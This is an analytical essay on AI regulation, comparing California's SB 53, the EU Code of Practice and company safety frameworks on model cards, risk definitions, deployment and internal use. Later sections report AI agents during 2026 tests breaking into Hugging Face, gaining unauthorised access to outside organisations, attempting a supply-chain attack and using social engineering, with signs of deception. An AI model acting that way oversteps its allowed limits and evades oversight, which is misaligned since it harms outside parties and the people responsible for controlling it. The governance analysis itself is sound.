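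Companies also developed model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Chan (2026) writes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code "formalizes this practice".

The Code doesn't specify how detailed the document must be. OpenAI's version has more than 30 principles, so hundreds of pairs could conflict. Chan argues that a developer need address only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, but should provide the system prompts for all its own products that use the model. For example, the chat prompt for xAI's Grok 4 included an instruction to be non-partisan on certain political questions, but the prompt for outside software developers did not. A regulator who saw only the chat prompt could overestimate the protection against manipulation.

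### One system card, checked against both lists

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. In the card, Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet both SB 53 and the Code, so it is fair to check the card against both. In the table, "asserted" means that Anthropic makes a general statement without the detail a reader would need to check it.

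| Item | What the card contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | | |
| Website and contact | Web address and a link to the support page | Present |
| Release date | The date on the cover | Implied |
| Languages | A statement that Claude is "multilingual", plus tests in several languages | Asserted |
| Kinds of output | Text only | Present |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; vetted users for Mythos | Brief |
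| Restrictions on use | A link to the Usage Policy | Present, by link |
| Risk assessments and results | Findings on weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment | Present |
| Outside evaluators | Most tests run in-house; contributions from METR and others | Present |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, with a reference to the framework for details | Partly present |
| **Model Report** | | |
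| Architecture | No section on it | Apparently lacking |
| Model specification | A link to Claude's constitution, but no section setting out the system prompt | Partly present |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Conclusions and some reasoning, with more in a separate Risk Report | Partly present |
| Safety margin | A "wider" margin for cyber safeguards, with no figure in the summary | Asserted |
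| Random samples from each test | No section on them | Apparently lacking |
| Security of the weights | No section on it | Apparently lacking |
| Plans for the next six months | No section on them | Apparently lacking |

Anthropic nearly satisfies the whole California list with a document it would probably have published anyway. It does worst on the simplest item, "languages supported," which most naturally means a list. Anthropic seems to have included some short statements, such as the one that Claude produces only text, because of the statute, so the law that drew on company documents now appears to influence them too.

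The gaps in the second half aren't violations, because Anthropic can send its Model Report to the AI Office privately. But they show how much of that European report the public may never see, even when the company publishes a long card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives more of the argument about risk, but the public version is redacted.

Even where the card is detailed, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement. In one test, a version of the model with reduced safety training scored in the range for Tier 2 of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared too easy to show differences between strong models. These reasons are sensible, but readers can't check them without the transcripts. The Code's random samples would give the AI Office some of that evidence.

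### Whether disclosure has become fuller or thinner

In 2025 several cards were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index changed its criteria and the companies it covered.

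SB 53 wasn't yet in force. If it had been, a late report on a covered model would have been a violation.

In the second half of 2026, the leading companies published long cards promptly. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release and has since kept a public log of changes. The log records that OpenAI corrected health-test scores after finding a faulty setup and removed a chart that could have caused confusion. Companies also disclose unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

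Companies still disclose little about how they build their models. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic's "lengthy" card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 omitted the number of parameters, the architecture, and details of the training data and methods. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose any of these. Some companies now disclose more about risks and tests, but it is hard to credit the statute with that improvement, since OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long cards before it took effect.

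Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with those from OpenAI and Google. The Norwegian centre's researchers assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models. A review of this kind can identify missing or vague information, but it can't establish whether the reported results are correct.

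Cards still don't cover every product. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in 2026, had no system card of its own, and the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover it. SB 53 required one only if Pro was a new or "substantially modified" model. If Pro was the same model with more computing time for each answer, OpenAI could argue that it had modified nothing. But extra time can also improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks, so the original risk assessment might no longer be accurate. The Code explicitly includes a material change in ability from extra computation among its grounds for updating a Model Report.

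The Midas Project made a more direct accusation in September 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but hadn't done so for its latest models. Astra's card does contain extensive tests of whether the model stays within its authorised limits. Those tests measure how the model behaves, but a risk assessment would also have to estimate how likely that behaviour is to cause a catastrophe and how far the safeguards reduce the danger. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a developer has conducted under its framework, so a long list of test scores may not be enough.

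## Which harms the laws count as catastrophic or systemic

The risk assessments that developers must report on cover a short list of dangers. SB 53 gives its list in the definition of "catastrophic risk", and the Code gives its own in an appendix on "systemic risk". Both lists resemble those in company safety frameworks, but SB 53's is narrower in one important respect and the Code's is broader.

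### California's definition

The definition in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) combines an amount of harm with a way of causing it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

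- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other sources are foundation models. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

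California's legislature didn't take its numbers from the companies. Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both refer to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the state's financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower. OpenAI now uses California's figures in its Frontier Governance Framework, although its phrase "greater than 50 fatalities" omits serious injuries.

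### The Code's four specified risks

The Code identifies systemic risks in two ways, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "two-track approach". A developer must look for risks that its own model might create, and it must always assess four specified risks. Appendix 1.4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, defines them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop or obtain.
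- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

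None of the four has a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

### Comparison with the companies' categories

The table compares the two laws with the triggers in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2024), the categories OpenAI has tracked since April 2025, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Danger | SB 53 | The Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
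|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, including accidents | Yes | Biological and chemical only | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Only without meaningful human supervision | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through automated AI research | Indirectly, through AI self-improvement | Through automated AI research, plus early work on models that undermine oversight |
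| Unsupervised murder, assault, extortion or theft | Yes | Not separately | No | No | No |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | No | Developers must consider it | No | No | No |

The laws match the companies' safety concepts most closely on weapons. The laws name loss of control itself as a harm, while the companies mostly track an ability that could lead to it, such as speeding up AI research.

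The companies have both added manipulation to their lists and removed it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, but the April 2025 version did not. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the 2025 version, OpenAI said it would track a capability only if the risk was "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list two months after the Code came out.

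OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, which people run through many accounts over weeks and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory test. But it is a weaker reason to have no tiers at all, because developers can test how persuasive a model is in conversation. California avoids the question, since no part of its definition covers a model that helped someone swing an election.

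### Testing the definitions on cases

Suppose a model helps 40 unconnected poisoners make a nerve agent, and each of them kills two people. Eighty people die, but no single incident kills more than 50, so the deaths don't amount to a catastrophe under SB 53. The statute doesn't define "incident", and a lawyer could argue that the release of the model was one incident with 80 victims. That argument is hard to make because the statute ties the incident to the model's act of providing help, which happened 40 times. But a model that could help so many poisoners would probably also create a foreseeable risk of one larger attack, and the developer would have to assess that risk. Under the Code, help with chemical weapons is a specified risk regardless of how the deaths are spread across incidents.

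If the model itself gets out of control and kills two people on each of 40 occasions, however, the developer would have to report all 40. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and these include any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

A second case is a model that makes hiring discrimination worse across a continent. This harm falls outside SB 53 for several reasons. It causes no deaths, it comes from millions of separate decisions, and sorting job applications isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. Lost wages could exceed $1 billion, but a job that someone never got is hard to describe as lost property. The Code requires the developer to consider the risk but may let it conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

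Suppose criminals use a model to attack a payment network, closely checking its work and approving every step, and cause $5 billion in damage. The attack does not meet California's test because the model had meaningful human supervision, though it would if nobody had been watching the model. The model also did not evade its users' control. The attorney general could argue that the criminals tricked it into evading the developer's control, but "evading" more naturally describes something a model does on its own initiative.

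This gap is hard to reconcile with the legislature's own findings, which list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a source of catastrophic risk and mention both malicious uses and malfunctions. SB 1047 had covered models that gave precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure. The Code and OpenAI's cybersecurity category both cover the supervised attack, so the gap in California's law can't have come from the companies' lists.

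The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fits the descriptions of both an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of control, but there were no reports of deaths or of damage near $1 billion. Only one type of critical safety incident requires neither physical injury nor a catastrophe. In that type, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This explains how California could conclude that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. The definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that might happen, so a near miss is relevant to a developer's risk assessment, but the reporting rule mostly applies only after people have been hurt.

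### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, named six types of systemic risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), they were cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 19 December 2024, reduced the six systemic risks to five by making automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" stayed on the compulsory list. The draft's examples were the wide use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the spread of a model's discriminatory patterns to the many products built on it.

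The third draft of the Code, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes that list, which also included privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer, and Lazaro Cabrera and Harris belonged to the large working group that commented on the Code.

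The final Code of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks but removed the word "optional". Under Appendix 1.1, which sets out five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, developers "will draw upon" a list of examples when they look for systemic risks. The examples include non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. A developer must therefore consider each of these, but it has to analyse a risk fully, and decide whether that risk is acceptable, only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

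### The legal reason and the objection to it

The drafters' reason comes from the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and simpler software also discriminates, so on this view discrimination usually isn't specific to advanced models. The drafters added that other parts of the Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, could deal with these risks better. The chairs kept to this reading in their statement on the final Code, where they asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

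*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) considers what "specific" could mean. Applying the word to whole categories of risk would rule out almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks, while applying it to anything the most advanced models can do, including writing ordinary text, would rule out very little. The paper favors a broad meaning but concludes that the law supports a middle one, under which a risk is specific if the most advanced models significantly increase it.

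Suppose an older model wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women, and the newest model does the same. Under the middle reading, the newest model's discrimination isn't systemic, even if employers in every member state use it, because the model adds nothing to the existing risk. If it wrongly rejected 12% of qualified women instead, the discrimination might be systemic.

Research is mixed on whether more advanced models are more biased. The paper cites some studies in which further training reduced explicit bias in larger models, and others in which implicit bias grew with model size. It still concludes that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic, partly because companies use the most advanced models more widely. That reason is less convincing, because wide use also depends on price and marketing, and a cheap older model may have more users.

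The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, made the fullest case against the drafters. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition expressly mentions fundamental rights and that the Act's explanatory recitals mention bias and privacy. The recitals also say that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, this form of discrimination meets even the drafters' test.

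CDT also doubts that other laws fill the gap. Most of the Act's rights protections apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A small company that builds hiring software on someone else's model has to manage the risks of its product, but it can't retrain the model if the model is biased. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights, and a model developer may not run such a service.

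CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups and researchers, adds that outside evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had identified. If the developer decided that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk, nobody would have to check that decision. According to a summary by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the Act's lead negotiators also wrote to the Commission that risks to rights can be systemic simply because very many people use a model.

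The drafters have the stronger argument about the word "specific", because the critics' emphasis on reach tends to leave that word with no effect. But the critics' reading fits the Act as a whole better, since it would be odd for legislators to name fundamental rights in the definition and bias in the recitals if almost no case of bias could qualify. The final text requires developers to consider these risks but does not require them to treat the risks as systemic, which is a defensible compromise. It may change little in practice. OpenAI's public framework describes a process for identifying systemic risks but identifies only the four that the Code specifies.

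In comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) criticised the focus on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". That criticism is weaker now because, after the Hugging Face attack, loss of control and cyber offence are no longer theoretical, though neither has yet caused a disaster on the scale described in SB 53. This is a reason to keep those risks on the list, but not to leave discrimination off.

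### Copying or a common source

The legal and company lists overlap, perhaps because lawmakers copied the companies or because both drew on the same security research.

The first Preparedness Framework is the best evidence that the Code copied company frameworks. Eighteen months before the final Code, it tracked four risks that match the Code's four almost one for one: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. The joint letter also quotes an explainer in which the Code's chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" with a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The Code's second draft listed "established practice" among the considerations for choosing risks, meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess some aspect of the risk.

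But much of the list has an older common source. Armies and emergency services grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together long before there were AI companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued two months before OpenAI published its framework, named those weapons, offensive cyber operations and the evasion of human control. These are close to California's three kinds of conduct. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the recital that explains systemic risk in the AI Act comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of international commitments for AI developers. The Hiroshima Code also covers bias and privacy, so this common source was broader than the final list in the EU's Code of Practice.

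The two explanations are also hard to separate because company staff helped produce the research. The May 2023 paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, which had more authors from Google DeepMind than from anywhere else, already discussed weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and models that spread by themselves.

Shared categories are weak evidence of copying, because anyone worried about mass casualties would think of biological weapons. Shared peculiarities would be better evidence, as when two students make the same unusual mistake in an exam. Here the peculiarities mostly count against simple copying. The Code kept manipulation after OpenAI had dropped it, and both laws include nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI doesn't track in its main categories. California added extortion and theft, and counted cyberattacks only if they were unsupervised. OpenAI's five criteria of April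 2025 resemble considerations in the Code's second draft, such as irreversibility and whether developers can assess a risk. But the draft came first, so if there was any borrowing, OpenAI probably borrowed from the Code.

Of the changes to the compulsory list, the removal of discrimination fits copying best, because it brought the list closer to the frameworks. The removal can't be explained by companies never having looked at the problem. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports a keyword search of the technical reports and model cards of seven American and Chinese model families from 2022 to 2025, which found that discrimination and hate speech were a main concern throughout. A keyword search shows only what developers mention and can't measure how well they deal with it, but this one does show that the drafters, who took the safety frameworks as their model, could have found precedents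 in other company documents.

The drafting records from December 2024 to March 2025 could settle why discrimination moved. Companies had access to the drafters, and if they asked for the change and the drafters adopted their arguments or wording, that would point to company influence. If the Commission's lawyers were the first to read "specific" narrowly, the resemblance to company lists would be largely a by-product of the Act.

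The companies' documents contained little on other harms for lawmakers to copy. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers rarely mentioned addiction to AI assistants or the loss of skills through relying on them. Only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with such threats to users' minds. SB 53's definition doesn't cover these harms, and the Code comes closest with its reference to "public mental health". Other academics and the media had discussed these threats widely, so lawmakers could have learned of them from those sources. But technical AI researchers had neglected them much as the companies had, so the omission doesn't show whether lawmakers followed the companies or the researchers.

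## Regulating the model rather than its deployment

To judge how likely the harms they list are, both laws rely mainly on testing the model, a method that AI companies had already developed. Critics think this method is based on the assumption that danger lies in the model itself and not in how people set it up, supervise it and use it. If they are right, lawmakers adopted a method that misses dangers arising from those human choices.

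The wording of the Code seems to support the critics. Recital (b) of the safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, limits the chapter to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems". The model is the trained set of weights. An AI system is what someone builds around it, including the interface, the filters, the tools it can operate and the accounts it can log in to. One company may use a model to draft emails that a clerk reads before sending, while another may let the same model run its servers overnight with an administrator's password.

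### The argument from context

The argument starts from the premise that harm depends on a model's surroundings, such as its tools, permissions, supervision and users. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which a criminal doesn't have to show the model. The model could avoid helping only by refusing to write any such emails, including legitimate ones.

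In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology reaches the same premise from system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems controlled by software. Dobbe separates the reliability of a component from the safety of the whole system. A reliable model is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial-recognition program can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

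The way a company deploys a model can greatly affect how much harm it does. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and a company gives it a million tasks, so it makes about 100 harmful mistakes. If a person approves each important step and catches 95% of the mistakes, about five get through. If nobody checks, they all do, and wide permissions let each one do more damage. A test of the model alone would find the same error rate however the company deployed it.

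The other premise is that model tests don't cover these surroundings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls most safety work on frontier models "upstream" because it considers properties such as a model's ability to evade human control apart from any particular application. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream". Engineers assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. If harm depends on the surroundings and the tests leave them out, a passed test doesn't show that a particular use is safe.

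Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumption survives because it would be "convenient for everyone if it were true". Companies could then tell whether a model was safe enough to release, and it would be fairly clear who should pay when something went wrong. This explanation is close to cognitive capture, but regulators may prefer inspecting a few models to inspecting thousands of products whatever the industry thinks. Lawmakers could also have heard the criticism in time, since Dobbe (2022) had already argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that design choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe.

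### What a model test can show

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any context, and that training a model to refuse such requests therefore makes sense. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for or against either don't help. In practice, the two sides disagree fairly little.

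Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, since nobody can fully specify what such a model should and shouldn't do. He suggests simpler, purpose-built software for many safety-critical settings. That may be good advice for a hospital or an airline, but it is less useful to a regulator of general-purpose models that companies already sell. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece that quotes Dobbe, illustrates a separate worry about certifying frontier models with the example of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until the result was negative.

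The strength of this criticism depends on why the model passed its tests. The result carries over to most deployments if the model can't do something dangerous even with good tools and a skilled user. It carries over much less well if the model can do the dangerous thing but refuses, because users may get around the refusals or disguise the purpose of a request. Early company frameworks relied heavily on inability, which was reasonable when models were weak. OpenAI can't make that case for Astra, which it rated as Critical in cybersecurity, so it has to justify the release with refusals, access limits and monitoring. The criticism has therefore become stronger as models have improved.

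The critics still see a use for capability thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend testing models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can strengthen defences outside the model, such as email scanners. They want third parties to lead this work, because a developer that builds the best possible attack may find a danger it can't remove and then have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. Thresholds work well as this kind of warning but are poor evidence that everything below them is safe.

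### What the two texts require about use

Recital (b) continues after the words "not AI systems". It states that developers should also consider, where reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available while it runs. Several of the Code's detailed provisions put this into effect:

- Tests must match the expected use, for example by giving the model the same tools as the products planned for it.
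- The possible sources of risk include access to tools, the level of human oversight, and the number of businesses and individuals using the model.
- After release, the developer must gather information about the model's effects, and must monitor the model as part of any AI system that it provides itself.
- A material change in how people use the model, or in the systems that contain it, is a ground for updating the Model Report.

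The Code takes deployment into account. For example, a developer might test a model as a chatbot and later give it a web browser and the ability to run programs. If the new tools materially undermine the developer's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, the Code requires the developer to repeat the full assessment and update the report before offering the new version.

A narrower criticism is more convincing. The Code requires developers to define risk tiers by capability but makes other criteria optional, so the tiers can leave out permissions and supervision. Only the developer has duties under the chapter, and it may know little about what its customers build. It must document how systems use its model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". If it lets people download the weights, it may not know who uses the model.

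The AI Act covers some of these uses through its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must be designed so that people can oversee them. But the rules apply only to listed uses and certain regulated products, and many agents will fall outside them. For example, letting an agent pay an accounting firm's invoices without approval probably isn't a high-risk use, so the firm may have no duty under these rules to have someone check the payments. The model's developer may never learn about the arrangement.

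SB 53 contains less about use. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the statute doesn't require tests to match expected use, developers to monitor a model after release, or anyone to consider the number of users. It has no counterpart to the European rules on high-risk systems. Its definition of catastrophic risk does take context into account, since it covers a developer's "use" of a model as well as its release and treats an attack differently if a person supervised it. The criticism therefore fits California better than Europe, although the legislature largely left companies to decide whether context was relevant.

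### Internal use

Rules built around release are hardest to apply to a developer's own use of its models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run versions internally that almost never refuse a request. Unlike an outside customer's chatbot, those versions may be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Nobody outside the company sees them in use, so customers, researchers and journalists can't report problems as they can with a released model.

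California's rules on internal use are clearer than Europe's. A large frontier developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The periodic summaries the developer sends to the Office of Emergency Services cover models it never releases. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

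The statute doesn't define "extensively", so a developer's framework could measure use by the number of staff involved. If five researchers used an unreleased model to direct 10,000 agents that rewrite training software overnight, the use would be tiny by that measure, though very large in computing power or influence on the next model. The clause is meant to catch risk before a model goes into serious use, so the amount and importance of the work would be a better test than the number of people.

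Kwon and Casper identify two further gaps. First, internal models can change continuously, but the company reports only at intervals and decides which changes are material. If fine-tuning raises a model's success rate at a dangerous task by half a percentage point a day, no single change looks important, but after 40 working days the rate has risen by 20 points. Second, the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them.

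It isn't settled whether the European rules apply to internal use at all, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. Kwon and Casper lean towards the view that they do. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into such a system. On their reading, the exemption for systems made solely for scientific research wouldn't cover a model that speeds up commercial product development. But even if they are right, the detailed Model Report is due under the Code when a model goes on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would receive mainly the general framework.

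Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the risk comes from customers' use. The companies' own documents were less limited, which suggests that the laws did not inherit these gaps from them. In 2023, Anthropic's first policy applied its deployment measures to internal use. Lawmakers could have written broader rules here by following company practice more closely.

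Two studies from 2026 propose ways to fill the gaps. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer must reveal about internal use. They would have developers disclose, among other things:

- which tasks the models perform, and how long they work without human direction, from seconds to days
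- what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether the company has tested if its models can fool the software that monitors them
- which uses it prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access

Developers would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. The proposal defines internal deployment by the work a model does, such as maintaining core infrastructure or generating training data, so the definition also covers models the public can buy. This comes closer to regulating deployment than any provision in either law.

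Even with better disclosure, outsiders still have to rely on the company's account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends placing independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether the models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

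Two small trials have taken place. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessments, but neither SB 53 nor the Code requires them.

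### The test incidents of 2026

Testing caused several of the year's best-known incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Constantin reports that an Anthropic model under test gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. A third incident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose job is to find such dangers.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. The AI agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off some safety filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute knew of no real-world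 harm.

The test set-up clearly contributed. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had set up some tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't realised that they needed to forbid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). But the model contributed too. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that it hadn't anticipated the extent to which the agent's activity showed signs of new and potentially deceptive behaviour. In October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). The title refers to "alignment failures", so the institute did not attribute the incident to its own set-up alone. An inquiry into only the model or only the set-up would have missed part of the cause.

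None of the three cases fits easily into a law that centres on release:

| Event | Deployment under SB 53? | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | No, internal testing | No, according to the state | Yes, within five days, if the Act covers the test |
| Anthropic model enters three organisations | No, testing | Probably not, without injury or catastrophic harm | Yes, within five days, if the Act covers the test |
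| Agents act against outsiders in AISI's test | No, access for evaluation | Probably not | Unclear; perhaps a near miss |

SB 53 is right not to count access for evaluation as deployment, because otherwise a developer would have to publish a transparency report before an outsider could test the model. The duty to report critical safety incidents still applies during testing, but it rarely covers an event without injury or catastrophic harm. The exception for deception wouldn't cover AISI's case, because it concerns a model that deceives its own developer, and the targets in that case were outsiders.

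The Code's rule is broader. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. This duty applies throughout the model's life, including development. A failed attack may still be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own, but it can oblige the developer to reassess the model, or a similar one, and update the Model Report.

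### The Commission's inquiries

All this assumes that the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies that as the open question in the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The lawyers who doubt that the Act applies have a straightforward case, because both companies' incidents happened during tests.

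One reply is that the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is no longer in a laboratory. But the Act's language on real-world testing is meant for planned trials, and neither company planned for its agents to attack anyone. A better reply is that a developer with models already on the market has a continuing duty to assess and reduce their risks. An escape by a similar model in the laboratory is evidence about those risks, so the Commission could ask how the developer responded to it without regulating the test itself. Stanciuc reports a related theory from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

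The inquiries were still at an early stage on 6 December 2026. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. A spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing the replies". It wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU. The decision on formal proceedings could slip to January.

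According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, the AI Office's requests to developers cover external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Most of this concerns what surrounds the model. The Commission can ask such questions because the Code and the Act cover more than model tests, but if the exclusion for research applies to the escapes, it may be unable to penalise a company for its answers about them.

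## Why developers' vocabulary prevailed over standards and safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long assessed a machine together with the people and equipment around it. Standards bodies had published general methods for managing risk before any AI company published a safety framework. Lawmakers who began work on advanced AI in 2023 therefore had alternatives to the companies' concepts.

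### The alternatives in 2023

ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, is meant for any organisation. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies its risks, and analyses how likely and how serious they are. It then reduces the ones that exceed its limit and keeps monitoring its risks. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts this process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December with requirements for how a company manages AI, such as clear responsibilities, impact assessments and internal audits. An outside body can certify that a company meets these requirements.

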